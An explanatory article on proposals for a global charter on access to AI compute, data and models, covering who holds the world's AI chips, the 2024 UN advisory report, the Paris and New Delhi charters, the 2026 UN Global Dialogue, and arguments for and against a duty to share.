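# Proposals for a global charter on AI resources and compute access, and their precedents

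## What AI resources are, who holds them, and what a charter could do

A global charter on AI resources would be an international text setting the terms on which countries get the computing power, data and models that artificial intelligence depends on. Governments, United Nations bodies, researchers and campaign groups have proposed versions. They are responding to how concentrated AI computing power is. Roughly three-quarters of it is in the United States, and five American companies own most of the world total. A charter on access differs from a cap on AI development, which would limit how capable anyone's systems may become, but some proposals combine the two.

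Much of the confusion in this debate comes from loose use of the words "access" and "charter". "Access" may mean owning a data center or having a chatbot account, and "charter" may mean a page of principles or a treaty with inspectors.

### Compute, data and models

AI resources are the compute, data, models and skilled people a country needs to build or use AI. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates trends in AI, and many of the figures below come from its databases. Companies install the chips in data centres, the largest of which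 draw as much power as a small city.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using a huge set of examples until its output is good. For a large model, this takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute per question, but every new question requires more computation.

Customers usually rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Comparing whole stockpiles is harder because chips differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them all into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips,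 both of which matter in practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images, recordings and code, or medical scans and crop records for specialised uses. A model is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

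Some of these resources are easier to share than others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts them into data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, and asks whether one person's use of each leaves less for others. Copying a dataset or a weights file takes nothing from the original, although hosting and maintaining it takes effort. An hour on a chip, however, can be used only once. Garrido-Merchán wants to govern all five as commons, in the tradition of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages manage fisheries and irrigation. But unlike the resources in Ostrom's classic cases, a data centre is easy to keep people out of. Anyone who hopes to run frontier compute as a commons therefore first has to persuade its owners to allow access.

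That ease of exclusion is one reason so many governance proposals focus on compute. A government can distribute it in measured amounts or withhold it. Compute is also physical, which makes it easier to track. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to follow construction, and covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that customs records give a fair idea of where advanced chips end up, because nearly all of them go to Taiwan for packaging. Very few firms make these chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia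 in 2026.

Estimates of who holds compute have a wide margin of error, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. A charter that allotted compute by national share would have to rely on figures this uncertain. Those figures would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so a pledge of a fixed number of today's chips would halve relative to new sales in that time.

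### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | What it lets a country do | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Train, adapt and run whatever models its own people can manage, on data that stay at home | Chip sellers and their governments, by refusing new chips, parts or software; also the site's operator, if foreign |
| Renting remote compute | Much the same work without building anything, for as long as it can pay | The cloud company, or the government with authority over that company |
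| Using a finished model | Get answers and build products, within limits the developer sets | The developer, its cloud host, or either one's government |
| Running an open-weight model | Run, study and modify a model whose parameters are public | Nobody can recall a copy, but the developer can stop publishing new versions, and the country still needs compute to run it |

Renting compute can be a workable alternative to owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent the vast majority of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms can also rent compute abroad. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs of a domestic data centre against the benefits before promoting one. A country with no large data centre can therefore still train a model, but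 it has no assurance that the provider will renew its contract.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run the site. Part of the reason is that the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. A "national" data centre might therefore be one located in the country, one with a domestic owner, or one subject only to the country's own laws, and meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the other two.

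Access to finished models is the cheapest kind and the easiest to withdraw. Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-member expert body that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Governments can also restrict access. By mid-2026 the American administration had imposed and then lifted restrictions on access to advanced models, prompting calls in India for faster work on domestic AI. The panel also objects that most member states rely on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

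Open-weight models address much of that complaint, because anyone who has the weights can examine and change them. Compute is still a constraint, though it may be loosening. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But conditions are harder to enforce on open weights, because a supplier can suspend the cloud account of a state that breaks its commitments but cannot withdraw a file the state has already downloaded.

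### Who holds the world's compute

Published shares of AI compute differ mainly because they measure different things: where chips end up, who owns them, who runs the data center, or how much electricity it can draw.

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's newest figures, which are based on customs and production records. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 reports from the same research. China has about 18% of the chips, but its share of computing power is much lower because it relies more on less powerful ones.

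The older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are cited more often, including by the UN panel and UN News (2026). They are shares of the combined performance of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, which leaves out many chips in smaller or unreported sites. Epoch AI dates the same split to May 2025. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Signé, 2026) also gives the American share as about three-quarters, but of the 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in September 2025. That share helps show where compute is going but is a poor measure of who has it now.

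Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes chips these companies keep abroad, so it does not measure how much compute is in the United States. Companies own most of the compute that governments might promise to share under a charter, so a government would first have to buy it, tax it or legislate for it.

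The usual source on who operates AI compute is the Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers surveyed the large cloud providers. Deloitte cites the institute as finding that only 34 countries host any public AI compute (compute that outsiders can rent), that 24 of them have the kind suited to training, and that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* puts the number of host countries at 32, but by either count well over a hundred countries have none.

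Figures for poorer countries are much weaker, and some of the most popular ones do not measure AI compute. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025). The capacity figure covers all data centres, including those that store files and host websites. The Guardian Nigeria's later article, *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*, gives the continent's total as about 500 megawatts, or 1% of the world's. However, 500 megawatts is closer to 0.4% of the 122 gigawatts the article gives for the world. Africa's share of AI chips may well be even smaller, but neither source measures it.

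The much-quoted figure of 0.2% for Brazil's share of the world's computational power is less reliable. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, gave it while moderating the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), alongside a figure of 1% for Brazil's share of the world's data centres. He credited figures released that week, but the live captions garble the source's name, and it isn't clear whether "computational power" meant AI chips or all computing. The number is plausible, but a treaty negotiator would want a more reliable one.

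The World Bank's comparison by income group is more reliable. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent out space to many customers. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These figures are again not specific to AI, and they exclude the sites that the largest technology companies build for themselves, so they probably understate the gap in AI.

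Compute is also unevenly distributed among rich countries. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Several wealthy states would therefore enter negotiations over a charter seeking compute rather than offering it.

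### What signing would oblige a state to do

Several international texts on AI already exist, and the commitments states make in them differ widely from one text to another. The examples here come from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

A declaration records what governments agree on at a given moment. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, from the first AI Safety Summit, called for closer cooperation on policies that address risk. A state that signs a declaration and then does nothing breaks no law, though it may be embarrassed.

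A voluntary charter or code has no more legal force than a declaration, but it can set out principles in more detail, describe programmes and invite states or companies to join them. The G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 produced a code of conduct for advanced AI and left each jurisdiction to choose its own approach. The charter from the 2026 New Delhi AI summit is also voluntary. The name "charter" does not show whether a document is binding, since the Charter of the United Nations is a binding treaty.

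A binding treaty obliges each state that ratifies it to carry out its terms, usually by changing domestic law, and gives the other parties grounds for complaint if it does not. The only one on AI so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which had ten signatories that September, including the United States and the European Union. Signatories are not bound by it until they ratify it. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require anyone to share computing resources.

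An operating institution has staff, a budget and equipment, and its members must fund it as well as follow its rules. UNCTAD suggests a shared AI facility modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Treaties and operating institutions often go together, as they do at CERN, where the treaty obliges members to pay and the laboratory runs the machines. Both matter to a country short of compute, because declarations and voluntary charters can steer money that governments already want to spend but can't provide GPU-hours if the money doesn't arrive.

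Many countries are absent even from AI initiatives that require little of their members. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of seven major initiatives.

### The main positions

UNCTAD makes the broadest proposal, calling on governments to treat AI as a public good and make infrastructure, data and skills accessible to every country. Supporters of conditional access would open advanced compute only to states that accept limits or inspections, partly on the model of the nuclear agreements. Others propose that countries lacking compute buy or own it together. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* defends a modest version of this, in which states pool just enough compute to make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible. It argues that a supplier can ignore a government's rules if that government has no alternative.

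The remaining position is that supply will come through the American or Chinese bloc whatever anyone signs. Chip production has become a binding constraint in 2026, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to direct every chip to its highest-value use. That leaves little room for allocating chips by need. The UN's approach is also criticized by some who share its aims. A writer at Tech Policy Press objects that it relies on private investment to build national compute, and so risks deepening the dependence on large technology companies that it is meant to end.

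## What the existing charters and United Nations proposals say

No multilateral AI text yet obliges a government to supply compute to another country. The closest ones date from 2024 to 2026. The first, a UN advisory report, proposed a global fund, and two summit charters and a UN meeting in Geneva followed. Over those two years, many more countries endorsed the idea of access, but the plans became vaguer.

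### The UN advisory body's report of 2024

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Three of its seven non-binding recommendations dealt directly with AI resources.

The advisers proposed a capacity development network that would link training and research centres to offer expertise, compute and training data to researchers, entrepreneurs and officials. They also proposed a global fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". Companies could give the fund GPU-hours, datasets or models instead of money. The advisers' proposed global AI data framework would set common definitions and principles for training data, and standards for recording where data come from. It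 would also include arrangements such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people who supply them.

UN member states responded within days in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Some of the recommendations have since made much more progress than others.

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 |
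| Policy dialogue on AI governance | It met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 |
| AI standards exchange | The UN's telecommunications agency and two international standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025 |
| Capacity development network | In the compact, states agreed to encourage partnerships on AI skills, open models, data and compute, but did not create the network |
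| Global fund for AI | In the compact, states asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing; he was still proposing the fund in February 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | States passed data governance to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | The UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025, with a remit wider than AI |

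States have mostly set up the bodies that meet and write reports, and have held back on anything that would cost them substantial money. Even the scientific panel met some resistance, with the United States and Paraguay voting against appointing its members and 117 countries voting in favour, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the registry for German internet addresses.

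Guterres later proposed $3 billion for the fund, around the time of the New Delhi summit, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. That is a large sum for a UN fund but not for AI hardware. At, say, $30,000 a chip, it would buy 100,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would amount to about 0.6% of the world's AI compute. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on the summit, notes that India alone is aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The fund could still matter a great deal to countries with no AI chips, particularly if it bought time on existing machines, but it could do little to change who holds most of the world's compute.

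### The Paris Charter of February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris produced two texts. Dozens of countries endorsed a general statement, but only ten adopted the Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Neither the United States nor China adopted the charter. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* dates the adoption to 11 February 2025.

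*The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) opens with the principle that "AI development, deployment and governance must be in the public interest". It adds that the public interest differs between communities and countries, and that people need opportunities to help decide what it is. The more practical provisions concern data and openness. Digital Policy Alert highlights accessible, high-quality data, privacy protection and open public goods. The news service MLex, in *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025), emphasizes a promise to build a "resilient ecosystem" for open models and standards.

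This approach suits the resources that are easiest to share, because ten governments can publish datasets and fund open models without giving up any chips. But the charter is voluntary and has no budget of its own. The closest thing to one was Current AI, a separate foundation launched at the same summit with an initial $400 million for public-interest AI.

The wider statement went slightly further on development. It refers to an "urgency to narrow the inequalities" and to helping developing countries with capacity-building (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Singh and colleagues list 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse it. British officials objected that the text was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security, while the American vice president complained in his speech about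 excessive European regulation. The American refusal is part of why the country's signature in New Delhi a year later attracted so much attention.

### The New Delhi charter and declaration of February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, and made "democratizing AI resources" one of its seven themes, each of which had a working group. According to the podcast interview *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant, chaired the AI resources group alongside Kenya and Egypt, and over 30 countries and several international organisations took part.

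The group had about three and a half months. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025) invited delegates to a 90-minute video call on 6 November 2025 and asked for written comments within a week. A fairly ambitious issue note attached to the invitation referred to "shared compute hubs" and to AI resources evolving into "shared global Public Goods". It asked delegates for practical ways to pool infrastructure and asked what technology companies and advanced economies could contribute.

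Garg says the group consulted widely and tried not to start from the positions of the countries already ahead in AI. It heard concerns about the concentration of compute, poor access to good data, and dependence on foreign platforms. In a talk at the summit, included in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), he said most countries wanted both access to AI and "agency in AI", by which he meant systems that reflect a country's own languages and priorities.

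The group's main product was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, lists it separately from the summit declaration. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself. The working group included more than 30 countries, so some participants evidently did not endorse it.

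The more often quoted number, 92, is for the declaration. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the declaration mentions the charter in only one sentence. The endorsers "take note of" the charter "as a voluntary and non-binding framework" and describe its purpose as opening up the basic inputs for AI, encouraging innovation that suits local needs and making countries' AI sectors more resilient "while respecting national laws".

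Diplomats use "take note of" to acknowledge a document without approving it. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval in its own texts. The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but the same foreign ministries were choosing the words. The wording does not support Singh and Garg's description of the charter as "adopted in the summit's final declaration". DENIC correctly says that the more concrete documents accompanying the declaration "were not adopted by consensus".

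The endorsers gave slightly stronger support to some other summit products. They "recognize" that a set of voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI "would guide us", which at least implies an intention to follow them, but they did not go that far with the charter.

A draft dated 10 February, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same sentence on the charter as the final text, and the rest is nearly identical. The documents therefore don't support the idea that the United States had the language weakened at the last minute. However, that draft was marked "revised", so an earlier version may have been stronger.

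The condition about national laws also limits the charter's reach. An export control is a national law, so a country could support everything in that sentence while refusing to sell chips abroad. The declaration contains no sum of money, deadline or quantity of compute, and the words "compute" and "data" do not appear in it. NDTV's *85 Countries Rally Behind New Delhi Declaration* listed "affordable computing power" among the things delegates called prerequisites for AI adoption, but the official text has only "digital infrastructure" and "affordable connectivity" there. It also omits the November issue note's phrases about compute hubs and public goods.

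The declaration's vague wording helped bring in signatures. NDTV counted 85 countries as the summit closed, and DENIC gave 90 governments. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026), written by two advocates of open digital resources and published on 6 March, gave 91 signatories. The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. The list includes the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

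The declaration has fewer endorsements where the need for compute is greatest. By a count of the listed countries, only 12 of Africa's 54 UN member states endorsed it. South Africa and Nigeria did not. Nigeria is the only one of the ten Paris Charter countries that did not endorse the New Delhi text. A missing endorsement does not necessarily mean opposition, since governments sometimes fail to clear a text in time. Still, it is hard to present the declaration as the settled view of the countries it is meant to help.

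Some critics object to the charter's premise as well as its weakness. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and sat on the UN advisory body, told the session recorded by Digital Watch that "AI diffusion" resembles trickle-down economics. He objects that the term suggests technology will spread from wherever it is concentrated, when he thinks institutions have to intervene to make that happen. Supporters could fairly reply that a charter on sharing resources is itself an attempt to intervene. Its success depends on what follows, and the working group did propose a mechanism.

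### MAITRI, the proposed sharing platform

The mechanism is MAITRI, which stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure and is also the Hindi word for friendship. Garg described it as a collaborative platform to expand shared access to compute and data. It would be a digital public good that any country could adopt and build upon. It would also be voluntary and modular, so a country could take the parts it wanted.

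On compute, Garg spoke of making better use of existing machines and cutting transaction costs, with innovators and researchers as the first users. Governments would release datasets subject to their own laws, and the models would be open-source. Garg grouped all this under six headings: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context.

MAITRI was still "to be developed" when Garg spoke on 20 February 2026, the day after the declaration. The declaration does not mention it, and it has no document of its own among the official outcomes. Garg has also said little about the decisions that would turn it into a source of compute, above all who would put chips into the pool and who would pay for the electricity. A platform that matches researchers with spare capacity needs somebody to offer spare capacity. (A compute bank, which would own or buy its capacity, is a more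 demanding idea.)

Even a small contribution could meet much of the present demand. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, told the same session that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. She expects the need to reach 7.5 million hours over the next three years. India's public programme planned for more than 38,000 GPUs, which would produce 2.5 million GPU-hours in under three days of continuous use. Gitau's current estimate is low for a whole continent, equivalent to about 285 chips running all year, and presumably reflects what African researchers and firms could use soon rather than what they would use if compute were cheap. But if it is roughly right, a single middle-income country could easily supply the first stage of a sharing scheme, and the obstacle is whether any government will commit the hours.

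Sharing compute between countries also faces technical and legal obstacles. Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, a network of donors, argued that countries as far apart as India and Indonesia cannot practically share compute because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay is a problem for some live services, but it matters much less for training, where a job may run for weeks. Seow also objected that many countries require data to stay within their borders, which is harder to get around because it affects training as much as live services. He suggested that buyers combine their demand to negotiate lower prices from cloud companies, which would not require them to share machines.

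### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN process has a broader membership and a firmer institutional basis than the summits. The United Nations (2026) traces the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to the Global Digital Compact and General Assembly resolution 79/325. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that more than 60 ministers came. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had already voiced US opposition to the Dialogue in New Delhi, where he was promoting American AI exports.

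*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, describes access as one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, safety and human rights. The initiative brings together companies, academics and human rights groups.

The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, which is their own account of the discussion and does not commit the participating countries. Its passage on access is stronger than the New Delhi declaration in one respect, because the co-chairs name the problem. In the extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they list computing power and data among the "persistent divides" that shape which countries can develop and govern AI. They call sustained investment, capacity-building and access to technologies and resources "essential". They do not say in the extract who should invest, how much, or by when, and they present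 these points only as areas of "emerging convergence".

The co-chairs also wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which reflects the same complaint that Garg heard in the working group. A country that subscribes to a foreign model has access, but to have capacity in the co-chairs' sense, it would also need trained people and institutions, and probably some infrastructure under its own control. These cost more than a subscription, so the emphasis on capacity makes the missing funding a bigger problem.

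Civil society groups had wanted firmer language. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they call on member states to "commit to capacity development in a broad sense", covering technical, institutional and human rights capacities. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reported one concrete result from Geneva, a pledge on child safety, but the pledge covers age-appropriate protections and harmful content, not compute.

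The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Until governments agree on a method for allocating compute, detailed designs will have to come from outside the negotiations. New York University's proposed AI Infrastructure Access Framework is one such design. Like the advisory body's report, it has no legal force unless governments adopt it.

### Who checks whether anything arrives

Nobody is responsible for checking whether countries keep the promises they make at the AI summits. The series has no secretariat, and each host government sets its own agenda. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that no accountability framework tracks deliverables from one summit to the next, and warn that the commitments "risk becoming performative". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026)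 makes the same criticism of the New Delhi declaration and looks to the UN Dialogue for a way to track commitments. The Dialogue's first meeting did not create one for compute. The Dialogue does have a mandate from the General Assembly, though, and the UN's permanent staff could publish a yearly count of GPU-hours delivered if states asked for one.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila compare the declaration with recent trade agreements, including those between the United States and India and between the United States and Indonesia. Those agreements require changes to national policy and law in favour of free data flows and stronger protection for trade secrets, and contain no real commitments to transfer technology. So governments that would only "take note of" a charter on sharing AI resources accepted binding terms that, in Chandrasekhar and Ávila's view, entrench the largest AI companies. This is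 good evidence that governments chose to keep the charter non-binding, since it shows they can agree to binding terms on digital matters when they want to.

Thirteen AI developers that own most of the compute, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed their own pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Singh and colleagues summarise. The companies promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Neither promise involves giving anyone compute. The summit also brought announcements of over $200 billion in AI investment, but investors decide where that money goes, and the charter gives other countries no claim on what it builds.

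The argument for the summit process is that governments agree on an agenda before they commit money. Singh and colleagues consider New Delhi a precedent that later hosts will find "difficult to walk back", because governments there accepted access and development as proper subjects for AI diplomacy. There is some support for this argument, since the scientific panel and the Dialogue were only recommendations in 2024 and both were working by mid-2026. But neither requires states to give up hardware or large sums, and the proposals that do have moved much more slowly. Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, when Switzerland, one of the ten Paris Charter countries, could put delivery on the agenda.

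Some compute is reaching poorer countries by other routes. According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*, British deputy prime minister David Lammy used the New Delhi summit to announce support for what he called Africa's first dedicated public-sector AI computing cluster, at the University of Cape Town. The money comes through AI for Development, an aid programme begun at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, whose partners include Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Gates Foundation. Gitau has described negotiations with the UN Development Programme in Italy for 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would cover more than half of her estimate of Africa's yearly need. Neither project depends on the charter, and South Africa did not endorse the declaration.

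## The case for universal access, and whether computing power is what poorer countries lack

The Cape Town cluster and the GPU-hours Gitau is negotiating for are aid, which donors can stop giving. Supporters of universal access want a firmer guarantee, and they argue that dependence on foreign AI is harmful in itself, that human rights law obliges states to share scientific progress, and that poorer countries have helped to build AI and deserve something in return. Each argument has some merit, but none directly establishes a right to GPU-hours. There is also good evidence, much of it from India, that chips sit idle when a government supplies them faster than people can use them.

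### The arguments for a duty to share

The worry about dependence is that a few countries will make AI and the rest will use it on terms they had no part in setting. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most of them lack the capabilities to "build, govern and benefit from AI". They may end up relying on foreign systems trained on their own data. In *Why We Need a Global AI Compact* (2024), Amlan Mohanty had already compared compute to electricity and called for a compact to "diffuse control" over it.

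Price makes the dependence worse. Computing costs about the same everywhere, so it is hardest to afford where incomes are lowest. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, which implies a chip costing about $1,500. The chips in AI data centres cost many times that, so these percentages probably understate the problem.

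A share of the world's compute might not end the dependence, since a country with its own chips still needs foreign suppliers for the next ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a New Delhi session that "we're in big trouble" if everyone's AI assistants come from a handful of companies on the American west coast or in China. But according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026), he proposed better open models, trained with contributions from many regions, as the remedy.

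The legal argument rests on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty of 1966. In Article 15, states recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In Article 2(1), each state promises to take steps towards the covenant's rights, alone and through international assistance, to the maximum of its available resources. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, conclude from these two articles that states are legally bound to help close the gap in AI. They offer four tests for any AI arrangement: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds local capacity. A gift of chips would do badly on costs and capacity if the recipient had to find the electricity and the engineers.

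The covenant is a good basis for asking for help, but it is too vague to support a claim to a particular number of GPU-hours. It calls for states to realise these rights progressively and does not specify how much a rich state must give, to whom, or in what form. A government could reasonably claim that its spending on vaccine research already counts. China ratified the covenant in 2001, but the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so is not bound by it. Effoduh and colleagues complain that earlier writing on the subject stops at principles and does not explain how to turn legal duties into working mechanisms. They suggest several mechanisms, including finance that mixes public and private money, phased access to compute, and data centres sited near renewable power. A state could adopt none of these and still plausibly claim to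 be complying.

People in poorer countries label training data for low pay, and their countries supply minerals, land, energy and water. If they helped to make the product, it seems fair that they share in the gains, and this argument from contribution does not depend on anyone's generosity. Gitau has proposed the most direct exchange, in which technology companies that want African data provide compute in return.

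An argument from contribution supports shares in proportion to contribution, not universal access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines much of the world's cobalt, would have a strong claim. A small island state with no mines or data-labelling industry would have almost none, however badly it needed compute. It is also unclear why contributors should be compensated with compute. A Kenyan data worker might well prefer higher wages to a national allotment of GPU-hours. Supporters of universal access therefore need the argument from rights or from need, and can use contribution only to strengthen particular countries' claims.

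### The civil society statement of July 2026

Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the case in much stronger terms on 3 July 2026, three days before the Geneva dialogue opened. The Forum has 45 member organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance has 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists their five demands. They want governments to end "AI extractivism", apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, hold corporations to account, govern data fairly and invest in public compute.

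In CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the coalitions write that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". Beyond a larger share of the existing industry, they call for a worldwide halt to selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, including social scoring and remote biometric recognition, and for a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations. They also propose a global public computing facility for researchers and innovators from developing countries.

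The 1992 UN climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share responsibility for protecting the climate, but those that have done more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it should do more. The coalitions apply this to AI by arguing that trade, tax and intellectual property rules transfer wealth from South to North and hold back digital infrastructure in poorer countries. They want global commitments to "underwrite" AI infrastructure and models in those countries.

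The comparison with climate is useful but incomplete. Climate negotiators can measure each country's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of what a country owes on account of AI, and the coalitions do not propose one. China also complicates the comparison, because the climate convention treats it as a developing country with no duty to pay, while the coalitions name Chinese corporations alongside American ones as the firms that dominate AI. An AI version of the convention would need a new list of payers, which China would presumably resist joining.

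Climate finance is also a mixed precedent. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, and they reached that level two years late. But they did agree on an amount, which governments have not done for AI.

### Access without a say in decisions

Some people who want AI to serve the public object to calling any of this democratic. Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies, who work on public participation in technology, argued in the Deccan Herald before the New Delhi summit that a narrow focus on access treats people as consumers. They want citizens to be able to contest AI systems and help shape them, and wrote that most consultation falls short of this: "participation without power is performance". They suggest borrowing from India's social audits, in which communities check how the government has run public programmes.

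A serious objection to a charter that counts only GPU-hours is that a government could receive thousands of chips and use them to watch its critics, and the transfer would still count as a success.

Supporters of access do want a voice, but mostly for states. The South Centre wants developing countries to take part in setting AI standards and safety tests, and a voice in standards is one of the four tests Effoduh and colleagues propose. Neither proposal would give a farmer or a benefits claimant any say over the systems her own government runs.

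A better reply is that people need resources to build an alternative to what the large companies offer. Masakhane, a volunteer community working on African languages, began in 2019 and 2020 with Bible translations published by the Jehovah's Witnesses, which were among the few texts available in many of those languages. It credited contributors as co-authors of its research papers and won a Wikimedia award in 2021. Its members took part in decisions from the start, without waiting for a state programme. But a group like this could do more with cheap compute, so participation and access don't really conflict.

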